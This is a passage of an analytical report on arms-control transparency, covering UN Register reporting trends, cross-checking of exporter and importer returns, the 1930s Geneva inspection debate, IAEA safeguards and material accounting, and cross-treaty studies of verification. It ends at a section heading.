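Until the mid-2010s, most of the decline in reporting came from states that used to file nil returns, according to Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar. These states had the least to complain about, since they neither bought nor sold major weapons and so had no purchases to expose. Nil returns made up 53% of all returns for 2007, 23% for 2014 and 14% for 2018. After 2014, more of the decline came from states that did trade in arms. Total returns fell from 56 for 2014 to 36 for 2018, with nil returns falling from about 13 to 5 and returns with actual transfers from about 43 to 31.

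Weak administration is a good explanation for the lost nil returns. An official with nothing to report can easily forget to say so, and a reminder helps. The 2000 group recommended that the UN enclose a one-sentence nil form with its yearly letter to governments. The number of states reporting, which had never passed 98 in the 1990s, reached 124 for 2001. The timing fits this explanation, although the UN was also planning new regional workshops, which may have contributed.

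The UN's published records left out some of the returns that states had filed. For 2017, Austria, Moldova, Monaco and Mongolia filed their returns in a database that the UN had discontinued, and the annual report omitted them. Bromley and Wezeman, in *Transparency in arms transfers*, counted the United States and China among the states that had reported for 2018, but the SIPRI study of June 2020 found neither return on the UN's website. A government that files a return and then cannot find it may well not file the next year.

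Lack of staff is a less convincing explanation for Europe, where the number of states reporting fell from 41 for 2013 to 24 for 2018. Many of the governments that did not report had the figures and sent them elsewhere. The Arms Trade Treaty requires almost the same trade data from its members, and 33 states reported under the treaty for 2018 but not to the Register. OSCE members also exchange their Register returns with one another, and 17 of the 34 that did so for 2018 never sent them to the Register.

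Competition from the treaty may help explain the later years of the decline, but it cannot have started it. Participation in the Register had already dropped below its early levels by 2007, and the treaty's first reports were not due until May 2016. Between 2016 and 2018, the number of states that reported to at least one of the three systems hardly changed, at 73 to 75 a year. Governments were still willing to report their trade, but they reported to fewer systems, and the Register was the obvious one to drop because treaty reports are compulsory.

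In 2022 the Arms Trade Treaty's reporting form included a question on whether the UN could also use the report for the Register, and 18 states said yes. A drafter who adds a new disclosure duty to an existing one should include such a question from the beginning, because it is a simple way to let one report serve both.

Secrecy has grown too, most clearly in the treaty reports, which members can choose to share only with other members. One state restricted its report in this way for 2015, four did for 2017 and 22 out of 63 did for 2021, according to UNIDIR. Some of this may be carelessness. Cyprus, Greece and Lithuania restricted their treaty reports for 2018 but published returns on their transfers through both the Register and the OSCE. Still, a neighbour outside the treaty cannot read a restricted report, and several major exporters and most importers in the Middle East and Asia had not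 joined by 2019.

Secrecy affects what states put in their Register returns as well as whether they file. Sweden's return for 2017 described one missile system precisely but gave the number as "Classified". Australia would not declare how many missiles or launchers it had imported from the United States, but the American return listed four. Wezeman suggested that states guard these figures because missiles are ammunition, and the size of a state's ammunition stocks often reveals more about how long it could fight than the number of its tanks or ships does.

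A state that has no objection to the duty can also stop reporting because of a political dispute. China reported for five years and then withdrew in 1998 because the United States had listed American exports to Taiwan, including 60 F-16 combat aircraft, in a footnote to the US return. Chalmers and Greene thought China's participation mattered more than the footnote, and advised suppliers to publish their sales to Taiwan elsewhere if they had to choose between the two. China was reporting again by the 2010s.

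UNIDIR thought that giving production a higher status could help to show that the Register does not demand more openness from importers than from producers. But it doubted that this would overcome the main obstacles to bringing states back, since many governments have weak procedures for collecting the data or none at all. The early loss of nil returns supports this judgement. It is less clear how the big importers that never report would respond, because producers have never had to report on equal terms.

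### Matching one return against another

Because both sides of a sale report it, a reader can check one government's return against the other's. If an exporter reports sending 20 tanks to a certain state, the reader can see whether that state filed a return for the same year. If it did, the reader can look for an entry in the same category that names the exporter and compare the numbers.

Chalmers and Greene compared exporters' and buyers' returns filed in 1997, which covered transfers made in 1996. Exporters had reported 152 transfers, but in 56 cases the buyer had filed no return. Of the remaining 96, only 40 matched the buyer's return, a rate of 42%. For the United States, the largest exporter, the rate was 18%. The United States did not then name the models it exported, which made its figures harder to reconcile with its customers'. It began naming them the following year, and the sources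 of many discrepancies became clearer.

Wezeman's count for 2017 gave a worse result. He first excluded 78 lines for items outside the Register's purpose, many of them museum pieces, and 6 lines from Italy that named no recipient.

| | Chalmers and Greene, transfers in 1996 | Wezeman, transfers in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in exporters' returns | 152 | 222 |
| Entries where the buyer also filed | 96 | 81 |
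| Entries that matched | 40 | 20 |
| Matched, as a share of those that could be checked | 42% | 25% |
| Matched, as a share of all entries | 26% | 9% |

The two counts may not have used the same test, so the fall from 42% to 25% is only a rough indication. Wezeman's test was lenient, accepting numbers up to 25% apart, yet he could confirm only 20 of the 191 tanks that exporters had reported, and none of the 154 attack helicopters or 19 warships. The drop in participation did at least as much damage as the disagreements, because for nearly two thirds of the exporters' entries in 2017 there was no return from the buyer to compare.

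Two governments can honestly report the same transfer differently. The Register counts a transfer when ownership and control pass to the other state, but each government applies its own rules about when that happens. Suppose an exporter ships 40 tanks in December and counts them at once, while the buyer counts them when they arrive in January. The exporter reports the tanks for one year and the buyer reports them for the next, so their reports disagree in both years. Leases also cause mismatches. The United States does not count leased weapons as transfers because it still owns them, but the states that receive them often count them.

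A rule that fixed one date for everyone, such as the day the buyer takes delivery, would remove many of these false alarms. The Arms Trade Treaty makes reports harder to compare by allowing members to report transfers they have authorised instead of those that took place, and to give values instead of numbers. If an exporter reports authorising $200 million of armoured vehicles and the importer reports that 60 arrived, the first report cannot be used to confirm the second.

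Comparing exporters' and importers' reports can also expose mistakes. Turkmenistan reported exporting 530 battle tanks and 134 combat aircraft to Russia in 1996, and Russia reported receiving none. Chalmers and Greene suspected that Turkmenistan had listed its own holdings on the export form by mistake.

Agreement between two countries' returns does not prove that either is true. In the 1990s Iran usually filed late, and its returns always exactly matched what its suppliers had already reported. It may have been copying them, in which case the match provided no independent confirmation. Comparing returns also cannot reveal a transfer that both countries omit. In 2017 Russia announced the delivery of at least four tanks to Belarus, but neither country included them in its return.

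### Weapons made at home

Matching depends on two governments keeping separate records of the same event. If a state imports 100 tanks and declares 60, the exporter's report may reveal the discrepancy. If the state builds the tanks itself, no foreign government has a report to compare with its declaration. The army and the factory could each file a report, but the same government controls both and can make their figures match.

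A duty to report production therefore needs another check. Inspectors could visit the factories, or readers could compare the production figures with changes in the state's declared holdings. That comparison is weaker than matching, because a state that hides 40 tanks from its production return can also leave them out of its holdings. It still makes concealment harder to sustain, because the state has to keep the two sets of figures consistent for years.

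Licensed production moves weapons from the part of the Register that other states can check to the part they cannot. The UN's booklet says that states need not report imports of components or, strictly speaking, of complete weapons shipped as kits. The importer may instead list the assembled weapons under national production, which states report voluntarily.

Suppose a state imports 50 tanks as kits and assembles them for its army. The supplier may report no exports and the buyer no imports, so their returns match. If the buyer then exports 10 of the tanks, it has to report them because they are now complete weapons. A reader of the Register would conclude that the state had 10 fewer tanks, although its army had gained 40.

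Wezeman found that states' returns generally left out kits and parts for licensed production, even where other sources widely reported the deliveries. A drafter could close much of this gap by counting a kit as a complete weapon when it leaves the supplier. That works less well once the buyer's factories make most of the parts. The drafter would then have to either set a minimum share of imported parts, which states would argue about, or tie reporting to something other than a shipment across a border.

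### The Inter-American convention

The Organization of American States chose such a trigger in 1999. Its transparency convention covers the same categories as the Register and requires yearly reports of imports and exports. According to the summary in the United Nations booklet, members must also give notice of new weapons, whether imported or made at home, within 90 days of their entering service with the armed forces. A tank assembled from a kit would therefore have to be reported after it entered service.

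The notices would also be much more up to date than the Register, where a state need not report a weapon delivered in January until the end of May the following year. But the convention does not require states to report their total holdings, so a state can keep the size of a large existing stock secret.

The convention has produced very little information. By mid-2020 half of the organisation's 34 members had ratified it, but Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found that only eight states had ever filed an annual report, and that none appeared to have filed one for any year after 2014. The organisation's members also had a separate arrangement to share their UN returns with one another. Eight states took part for 2010, two for 2012 and none after that.

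This record suggests that equal wording is not enough to make states report. It does not clearly show whether unfairness deters them, because the United States, the region's largest producer, never ratified the convention and did not match the members' disclosures. The convention also creates more work for small defence ministries than the Register does, because they must file within 90 days of each acquisition as well as once a year.

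## Checking the reports: paper returns, inspections and who is inspected

A foreign seller's return cannot confirm what a state makes for itself, so production figures need another kind of check. In 1934 and 1935, governments at Geneva argued over whether to rely on documents or visits. Nuclear inspectors have since used both. They examine nearly all the nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons, but very little of it in states that have them.

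### The Geneva dispute of 1934–35

In June 1934 the United States gave the Disarmament Conference a memorandum proposing measures that the 1925 treaty had left out. The memorandum, reprinted in the League of Nations' *Note by the President of the Conference* (1934), called for publicity for all arms production, state and private, and for "continuous and automatic inspections". A committee adopted draft articles along these lines on 2 July.

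The French delegate, Aubert, told the committee that earlier texts had failed because they did nothing about the inequality between producing and non-producing countries. He said international supervision would throw "a light of equal intensity" on both. Persia's delegate, whose country imported its arms, was glad that the question of equal treatment had been settled. The Swiss delegate, Gorgé, called the 1925 convention still-born and said that many signatories, including his own country, would not ratify it without a convention on manufacture. If he was right, the one-sided duty did more to defeat that treaty than the list of ratifications suggests, but Switzerland was the only state he named.

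The fuller American draft of November 1934, printed in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume III* (1936), required governments to report each manufacturing licence and each order within 30 days, and the year's output within three months of the year's end. A Permanent Disarmament Commission at Geneva would examine these returns and could send committees into every member's territory once a year or more often. If one state accused another of a breach, a special investigation would need a two-thirds majority of the Commission.

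What the visiting committees could have inspected is less clear. Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, told President Roosevelt that they could enter arsenals and private factories to find out how many arms were in production or in stock, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (1934). But Article 30 of the November draft limited them to questioning witnesses under oath and reading documents, which was close to what the US War Department wanted. In February 1935 the American delegation proposed redrafting the article's provisions on local inspection, and Washington agreed, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*.

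The War Department had also asked to exempt arms that a state made for its own forces, but Hull did not exempt them. With that exemption, importers would have had the same complaint as in 1925.

Britain accepted the returns but on 14 February 1935 refused inspection inside each country. Its delegate, Lord Stanhope, proposed that the Commission check the returns at Geneva, where it could ask for further documents and question witnesses. Britain also wanted the returns to contain less detail. Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal member of Parliament, complained that Britain would replace the number of each weapon with total values (Hansard, 1935). A British official told the American delegate, Wilson, that the Cabinet had refused inspection against the advice of Anthony Eden, a government minister. Eden later defended the decision in the Commons.

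### Would anyone falsify a return where no limit applied?

Stanhope defended the British plan in the House of Lords on 3 April (Hansard, 1935). He argued that nobody had a reason to falsify a return, because the convention let every country make as many weapons of any kind as it liked. If a committee did find an error, he said, the government concerned would apologise and supply the right figure, and nothing more would happen.

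The argument assumes that a state hides weapons only to avoid breaking a rule. But a state may also hide them from a rival. Let V be what a government gains by keeping its production secret, C what it loses if it is caught, and p the chance of being caught. A false return pays when

(1 − p) × V > p × C

Stanhope took V to be zero because there was no limit to evade, but his account of the apology implies that C is close to zero too. If C is zero, any gain from secrecy makes a false return worthwhile unless detection is certain. If C is nine times V, a chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. The absence of a limit therefore reduces the penalty for lying, but whether it also makes lying pointless depends on how much the state values secrecy.

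States seem to value secrecy even about legal arms. Romania secured an exemption from disclosure in 1925 for legal arms purchases, and Sweden and Australia have kept missile numbers out of the UN Register, although it sets no limits on arms. These governments withheld figures openly, which is different from falsifying them. But a compulsory return leaves no honest way to keep a figure secret, so a state that would leave a blank in a voluntary register may be tempted to enter a false number.

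One of Stanhope's own aims also undermines his argument. The aim was to give the world "timely information of any material increase in the armaments of any country". A government preparing a surprise attack would have the strongest reason to falsify its return, which is the return other governments would most need to trust.

Sir Herbert Samuel, the Liberal leader, put a case of this kind to Eden in the Commons on 5 March. He asked who could go to a country and find out whether it was making three times as many arms as it declared and secretly shipping them abroad. Eden had answered an earlier version of the question with "There are no limitations". He accepted that a limit such as a ban on guns above six inches would require inspection, but he thought that returns alone needed only a check of documents.

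Cecil, who had defended the 1925 draft in the Lords, replied to Stanhope that the British plan already provided for international supervision, so both sides agreed that the returns needed some guarantee. He did not dispute what might motivate a government to lie. "The whole question is what guarantee", he said, and he thought a visit to the country more likely to provide a good one than cross-examining an official at Geneva. His reply is sound, because there would be no need to examine witnesses if nobody had a reason to falsify a return. A government that files a false return can also supply false papers and a well-prepared witness, but it would find it harder to disguise a busy factory.

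Stanhope's argument about the practical burden was stronger. Arms production is continuous, he said, so a committee would have to visit a factory very often to know whether the declared output was accurate. Later experience supports him. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors can monitor a factory's output, but doing so at even one site in each country took a permanent presence, and those two governments had a ban to enforce.

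The American delegation had noticed the same feature of the convention as Stanhope but drew the opposite conclusion. In October, Wilson (1934) wrote in *The American Delegate (Wilson) to the Secretary of State* that without limits, inspection would only test the accuracy of returns, so an adverse finding would be less serious and inspection less dangerous to accept. He admitted that the inspection articles looked out of proportion to such a modest treaty, but he believed France and Russia cared more about them than about the rest of it.

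Stanhope was frank about Britain's other reasons. He expected several countries to refuse to ratify a treaty that required local inspection but did not limit arms, and he doubted that the US Senate would let a committee with Japanese members inspect American factories. He also wanted to keep local inspection as an inducement for a later treaty that did limit arms. Cecil found this baffling, since a state that objected to limits would hardly accept them in return for being inspected. The British weekly The Spectator, in *Great Britain and the Arms Traffic* (1935), called the British attitude "not inherently unreasonable" because it was a lot to ask of a country to let an international commission judge its government's good faith.

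By late March, fourteen states supported the American draft, but Japan sided with Britain on inspection. The committee adopted a report on 13 April and postponed the second reading until governments had studied it. In September the United States gave up its delegation's offices in Geneva.

### Nuclear safeguards and the bargain behind them

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty follows much the same principle as Eden did, that inspection should accompany a limit. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep that promise. The five recognised weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep making weapons, so the IAEA has no comparable promise to check. The IAEA's reports, measurements and visits are known as *safeguards*, and it applies them under three kinds of agreement.

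| States | Agreement | What the IAEA can check | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members without nuclear weapons | Comprehensive, on the model of the IAEA document INFCIRC/153 | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Material withdrawn for a permitted military use, such as submarine reactors |
| The five recognised weapon states | Voluntary offer | Civil plants that the state puts on a list | All military material, and any civil plant left off the list |
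| India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty | Item-specific | Named plants, equipment and material | Everything else, including their weapons programmes |

The item-specific agreements follow the same pattern as the arms trade. A state usually accepts one because a foreign supplier made inspection a condition of sale. A state outside the treaty can keep a reactor it builds itself closed to inspectors. Pakistan's power reactors at Chashma, which China supplied, are under safeguards, but the reactors it built at Khushab to make plutonium for weapons are not.

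In return for accepting inspection, the states without nuclear weapons received two promises. Article IV of the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no date for this and assigns no inspectors to check progress.

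Complaints about the bargain began before the treaty was finished. India refused to join and has long called it discriminatory. West Germany, Japan and other countries with large nuclear industries objected that inspectors would study their plants, interrupt their work and perhaps pass on what they learned, while American competitors faced none of this. In 1967 the United States and Britain responded by offering to open their own civil plants to inspection, and France, the Soviet Union and China later made similar offers. INFCIRC/153 also obliges the IAEA to protect commercial secrets.

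These offers eased the commercial complaint but not the military one. A weapon state can leave any plant off its list, and the IAEA inspects few of the plants that are on it. The IAEA has good reason to spend its money on inspections in states without nuclear weapons, where inspectors might discover that a state was starting to make them. In a weapon state, they could only confirm that it had not used a particular stock for a purpose the treaty allows anyway.

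That reasoning works if the aim is to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it doesn't help a state that wants to know how many weapons its nuclear-armed neighbour could build. The treaty's members without nuclear weapons also gave up much of their bargaining power in 1995, when the treaty was extended indefinitely. Until then, they could make renewal depend on progress towards disarmament.

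### How material accounting works

The IAEA relies mainly on accounting, with seals and cameras as a supplement. The operator of a plant measures the nuclear material that enters and leaves it, and about once a year stops to measure everything inside. The state sends the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors examine the records and take measurements of their own. They then calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

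material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

This is the bookkeeping identity for arms holdings, rearranged to find what is missing. Take a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It starts the year with 150 kg, receives 600 kg, ships out 590 kg and finds 155 kg at the end:

150 + 600 − 590 − 155 = 5 kg

The IAEA compares such differences with the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a state might make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which critics consider too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the US government has said that 4 kg can be enough for a weapon.

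A difference of 5 kg can arise without anyone taking plutonium, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg, almost nine significant quantities, had built up inside the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai. A difference below 8 kg does not rule out a real loss, because measurement errors can hide one.

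The significance of the 5 kg depends on how accurate the whole balance is. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, and inspectors set the alarm so that a plant that has diverted nothing triggers it only 5% of the time. The alarm level is then 1.645 standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of the balance | Alarm level | Result for a difference of 5 kg | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
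|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 3.3 kg | Alarm | 99% |
| 5 kg | 8.2 kg | No alarm | 48% |
| 80 kg | 132 kg | No alarm | 6% |

Inspectors can detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability only if the standard deviation of the plant's material balance is about 2.4 kg or less. A small plant may achieve this. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, has a design capacity of about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the standard deviation of its annual balance were 1% of that, it would be 80 kg, as in the last row. A loss would have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the annual balance to have a 95% chance of revealing it.

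Inspectors can partly make up for measurement error by calculating the material balance more often, so that less material passes through in each period, and by watching the routes by which someone could remove it. But the error still limits what any duty to report quantities can reveal. Anyone drafting such a duty should compare the smallest amount that matters with the error in the total, because a check can be very accurate in percentage terms and still miss enough material for a bomb.

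### Iraq and the undeclared programme

Material accounting tests whether a state's declaration is correct. It is much weaker at testing whether the declaration is complete, because it covers only the plants and material that the state has declared. Iraq showed how much undeclared activity it could miss. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared plants at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found no diversion of the material they checked.

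After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. They uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, mainly by electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the IAEA's inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq had also built a production site at Tarmiya and begun another at Ash Sharqat.

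The IAEA could account for the highly enriched uranium fuel that Iraq had declared, so a reader of the annual accounts would have seen nothing wrong. In 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait it had started a crash programme to build a bomb with that fuel. The Gulf War interrupted the programme. The regular checks were still useful, because without them Iraq could have diverted the fuel years earlier and at less risk.

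The 1972 model agreement already allowed the IAEA to ask for a *special inspection* if a state's information was inadequate. Before 1991 the IAEA had never used this power to visit an undeclared site. It tried to in North Korea in 1993, after chemical analysis suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but North Korea refused. The episode shows that measurements of declared material can expose an incomplete declaration, but a right to ask for access is weak if the state is willing to accept the consequences of refusing.

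In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that expands what states declare and where inspectors can go. A state that accepts it declares its uranium mines, certain research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make specified equipment, such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. It also reports exports of listed equipment, and importing states must confirm them if the IAEA asks, so the agency can match one state's report against another's. Inspectors can visit further locations at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when they are already on the site, and can take dust samples to check for traces of undeclared work.

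The Additional Protocol brings the disclosure duty closer to production. Material accounting would never cover a factory that makes centrifuge parts, because the factory holds no uranium. But the protocol is voluntary. More than 130 states have brought it into force, while others, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, have not. The five nuclear-weapon states have their own protocols with narrower duties, and the American one lets the government exclude anything of direct significance to national security. The changes prompted by Iraq therefore added to the duties of states that already faced full inspection and changed little for the states with nuclear weapons.

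### What the weapon states leave out of the global balance

An inspector would need the same four quantities to balance the world's plutonium as to balance a single plant's. The IAEA has all four for states without nuclear weapons but none for the military stocks of weapon states, which include most of the plutonium in weapons or set aside for them.

Under guidelines agreed in 1997 and published as INFCIRC/549, nine states volunteered to declare their civil plutonium every year: Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. These include all five recognised weapon states, but their military stocks are excluded unless a government has declared some of the material surplus. The states round their figures for separated plutonium to the nearest 100 kg, so rounding alone can conceal up to 50 kg either way, or about six significant quantities. China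 has published no declaration for any year after 2016.

The United States went further in 1996, when it published a history of its plutonium production and use since the 1940s. Its records listed about 2.8 tonnes more plutonium than it could find in its stocks. Most or all of the difference probably comes from poor early measurements and material lost in waste, but it equals 350 significant quantities. An honest declaration by a weapon state can therefore contain an error larger than the plutonium in some countries' entire arsenals. Opening the military plants to inspectors would not remove this error, because nobody can now measure what the plants produced in 1950.

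The missing baseline has held up talks on a treaty to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for a "non-discriminatory" treaty in 1993. Two years later the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon found a mandate that every state in the Conference on Disarmament could accept, because it left each free to raise the issue of existing stocks. The recognised weapon states and India want a treaty that covers only future production. Pakistan has blocked the start of negotiations since 2009, arguing that such a treaty would lock in India's larger stock.

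Pakistan has an interest in delay because it can keep producing in the meantime, but its objection also has a technical side. Suppose inspectors under a treaty on future production find 20 kg of plutonium in a military store, and the government says it made the material before the treaty began. Without a figure for the stock when the treaty began, the inspectors cannot use the accounts to disprove this. They might date the plutonium by measuring the americium that has built up in it, but this shows only when the plutonium was last chemically purified, and the state may refuse to let them sample material from a weapon.

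If the stocks were included, a state could still understate its opening figure, and inspectors would have little to compare it with. The strongest argument for an early declaration is that it commits the state to a number. Each later shipment, dismantled warhead and closed plant would then give inspectors another chance to find an inconsistency.

### Treaties under which the holders declare

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each member must declare all its chemical weapons within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, along with any plant that has produced them since 1946, and must then destroy them. The treaty has no separate category for recognised possessors. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them, with the United States and Russia holding the largest stocks. The United States destroyed the last of this total in July 2023.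 Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched the destruction.

The convention also places a heavier burden on states with large civil chemical industries. They have to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors visit some of them. A state that imports finished products may have almost nothing to report. This reverses the inequality of a trade register, although the convention also requires reports on trade in the most sensitive chemicals.

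Declarations have been incomplete here too. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors found gaps in its declaration and questioned them for years, and Syria amended it many times. In 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun, and UN-backed investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Any member may demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory, but no state ever has. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors observe that formal challenges tend to go unused when a great power backs the violator.

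The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took a similar approach to conventional weapons. Every year, each member reported the number and location of its tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. A tank from the state's own factory counted the same as an imported one. Other members could then send inspectors to count the weapons at declared sites. After the agreed reductions were over, the number of inspections a state had to accept each year was 15% of its declared units and sites. If inspectors chose at random, a surplus hidden at one declared site had a 15% chance of being found in a year and a 56% chance over five years (1 − 0.85⁵).

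The treaty's boundary treated the parties less equally. The treaty covered only the area from the Atlantic to the Urals, so weapons in Siberia or Texas did not count. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where its army kept them but the treaty did not count them. The treaty still gave neighbours in Europe a regular count of one another's forces until Russia suspended its participation in 2007. Russia withdrew completely in 2023.

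Both treaties imposed the same duty to declare on all parties, along with equal limits. The chemical convention bans the weapons for everyone, and the European treaty gave NATO and the Soviet-led alliance the same ceilings. Inspections therefore let each government check that its rivals were keeping to the limits it had accepted itself, which may be why nuclear-weapon states accepted inspection under these treaties but refuse it for their nuclear stocks.

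### What the Uppsala comparisons add

In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students looked for lessons for AI governance in a database of agreements from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Their two-day research event at the university produced three comparisons across many treaties.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these studies, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, somebody verifies compliance. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. At the third, states can only consult one another, and at the lowest there is no oversight. Nearly 40% of the agreements had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

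The count treats a minor regional pact and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one agreement each. A heading in the study presents the 40% as a share of "all regulated weapons", which the data cannot show. The study defines its top level as checking by an independent body, but its examples include the American-Soviet missile treaties, under which the two states checked each other.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined who carries out inspections, using 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% in two-party treaties. Their explanation is that hundreds of states could not easily organise visits to one another, and that a neutral inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss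 as political. The 4.9% represents at most five of the 99 mechanisms, so the tenfold difference is imprecise.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how demanding verification is. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions for satellites and other national means of observation, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. They chose the weights themselves, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access.

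| Agreement | Score | Who inspected or observed whom |
|---|---|---|
| START I, 1991 | 58.69 | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each other |
| New START, 2010 | 56.84 | The United States and Russia, each other |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | 53.74 | The United States and the Soviet Union, each other |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 48.82 | The IAEA, Iran |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | 36.47 | Members, one another from the air |
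| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 18.82 | Nobody |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention scores almost 19 but has no inspectors, so a low score should not be read as a small amount of inspection. The ranking also depends on the weights, which readers can change with an accompanying tool. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* listed papers introducing the underlying database as still forthcoming or under review.

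The paper attributes the highest scores to "political symmetry", in which both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand inspection. That fits the three missile treaties but not the Iran deal, which ranks fourth although only Iran had to open its nuclear programme. The other parties offered relief from sanctions in return. A state can evidently accept strict inspection that applies only to it, at least for a time, if it gets something else it wants. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later cut back the inspectors' access.

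None of the six variables records which parties face inspection. A treaty that opened every plant in one state and none in its rival could score as high as one that opened every plant in both. Judging a one-sided duty with such an index would require a seventh variable, the share of the parties' comparable capabilities that inspectors can reach. For plutonium under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that share would be close to 100% in Japan and zero for the military stocks of the United States, Russia and China.

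## Estimating the effect on the risk of conflict and arms races

A disclosure duty that binds one state but not its rival does not by itself make war more likely. The effect depends on what the rival does with the figures it receives and how the disclosing state copes without figures in return.

### How exposure can lower the risk or raise it

The usual argument for publicity is that it gives early warning. If neighbours learn that a state has tripled its orders for tanks, they can ask why, or prepare. The UN Register's yearly returns come too late to give good warning. The 1925 treaty would have given better warning of foreign warship orders, since the first report was due when the contract was signed.

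Publishing arms sales can also help suppliers restrain themselves. Suppose three exporters each sell 40 tanks to the same buyer. Each sale looks modest to the government that licenses it, but the buyer gains 120 tanks. If the exporters publish their sales, each can see the total and turn down the next order. A drafter who mainly wants supplier restraint therefore needs reports only from sellers.

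Buyers gain most from preventing false alarms. If a rival's intelligence service thinks a buyer has ordered 200 tanks, a believable return showing 100 gives the rival less reason to arm.

The same return can hurt the buyer by revealing its suppliers. A rival that wants an embargo learns which government to press, and a buyer with one main supplier is easy to cut off. The risk of attack depends more on how detailed the return is, since an enemy pilot could locate tanks from a list of depots but not from an annual total of 100.

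Other harms come from how states that must disclose respond. They may buy extra weapons to insure against stocks they cannot see, start making their own weapons, or stop reporting. The last two responses leave everyone with less information, so a demanding duty can reveal less than a milder one.

### A hundred tanks against 60 or 140

An example shows how the insurance works. A buyer holds 100 tanks, all imported, and its returns make the number public. Its rival makes its own tanks and reports nothing. The buyer's intelligence service thinks the rival is equally likely to have 60 or 140. Each army wants at least as many tanks as the other.

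The rival can plan exactly. If it has 60 tanks, it needs 40 more to match the buyer, and if it has 140, it has 40 to spare. The buyer can only plan around an average of 100 tanks for the rival, even though the rival has either 60 or 140.

| | Rival holds 60 | Rival holds 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer keeps 100 | Buyer 40 ahead | Buyer 40 behind |
| Buyer insures by ordering 40 more | Buyer 80 ahead | Level |
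| Rival reports, and the buyer orders only what it needs | Buyer 40 ahead | Level |

At $5 million each, the 40 tanks bought as insurance cost $200 million. If the rival reported its stock, the buyer would spend that money only half the time, or $100 million on average. On average, the rival's secrecy therefore costs the buyer $100 million and adds 20 tanks to the region.

The buyer will not always insure. Let c be the price of a tank, s the harm the buyer expects from being one tank short, and q the chance that the rival has the larger stock. The buyer needs the extra tanks only if the rival has 140, so ordering them pays when

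q × s > c

With even odds, s has to exceed $10 million for the buyer to order the tanks. A buyer that puts the harm at $8 million would order them if it knew the rival had 140, but it won't order them on a guess, so half the time it stays 40 short. Secrecy therefore makes some buyers buy too much and others too little. The effect on an arms race depends on how much the buyer fears a shortage, as well as how uncertain it is about the rival's stock.

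Suppose the buyer orders 40 more tanks and its next return shows 140. A rival producer that also has 140 will see that the buyer has caught up, but one with only 60 will see the buyer's lead grow from 40 to 80 and may conclude that the buyer is preparing to attack. It cannot easily tell, because a cautious buyer that doesn't know the producer's stock would place the same order as an aggressive one. If the producer had published its figure of 60, a cautious buyer would have had no reason to order more, so the order would have been a much clearer warning. Keeping its stock secret therefore makes the buyer's returns less useful to the producer.

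The rival may respond by building 80 tanks to match the buyer's 140. The buyer cannot see those either, so the rival would then have the large hidden stock that the buyer mistakenly feared when it placed its order.

### Fearon's argument about private information

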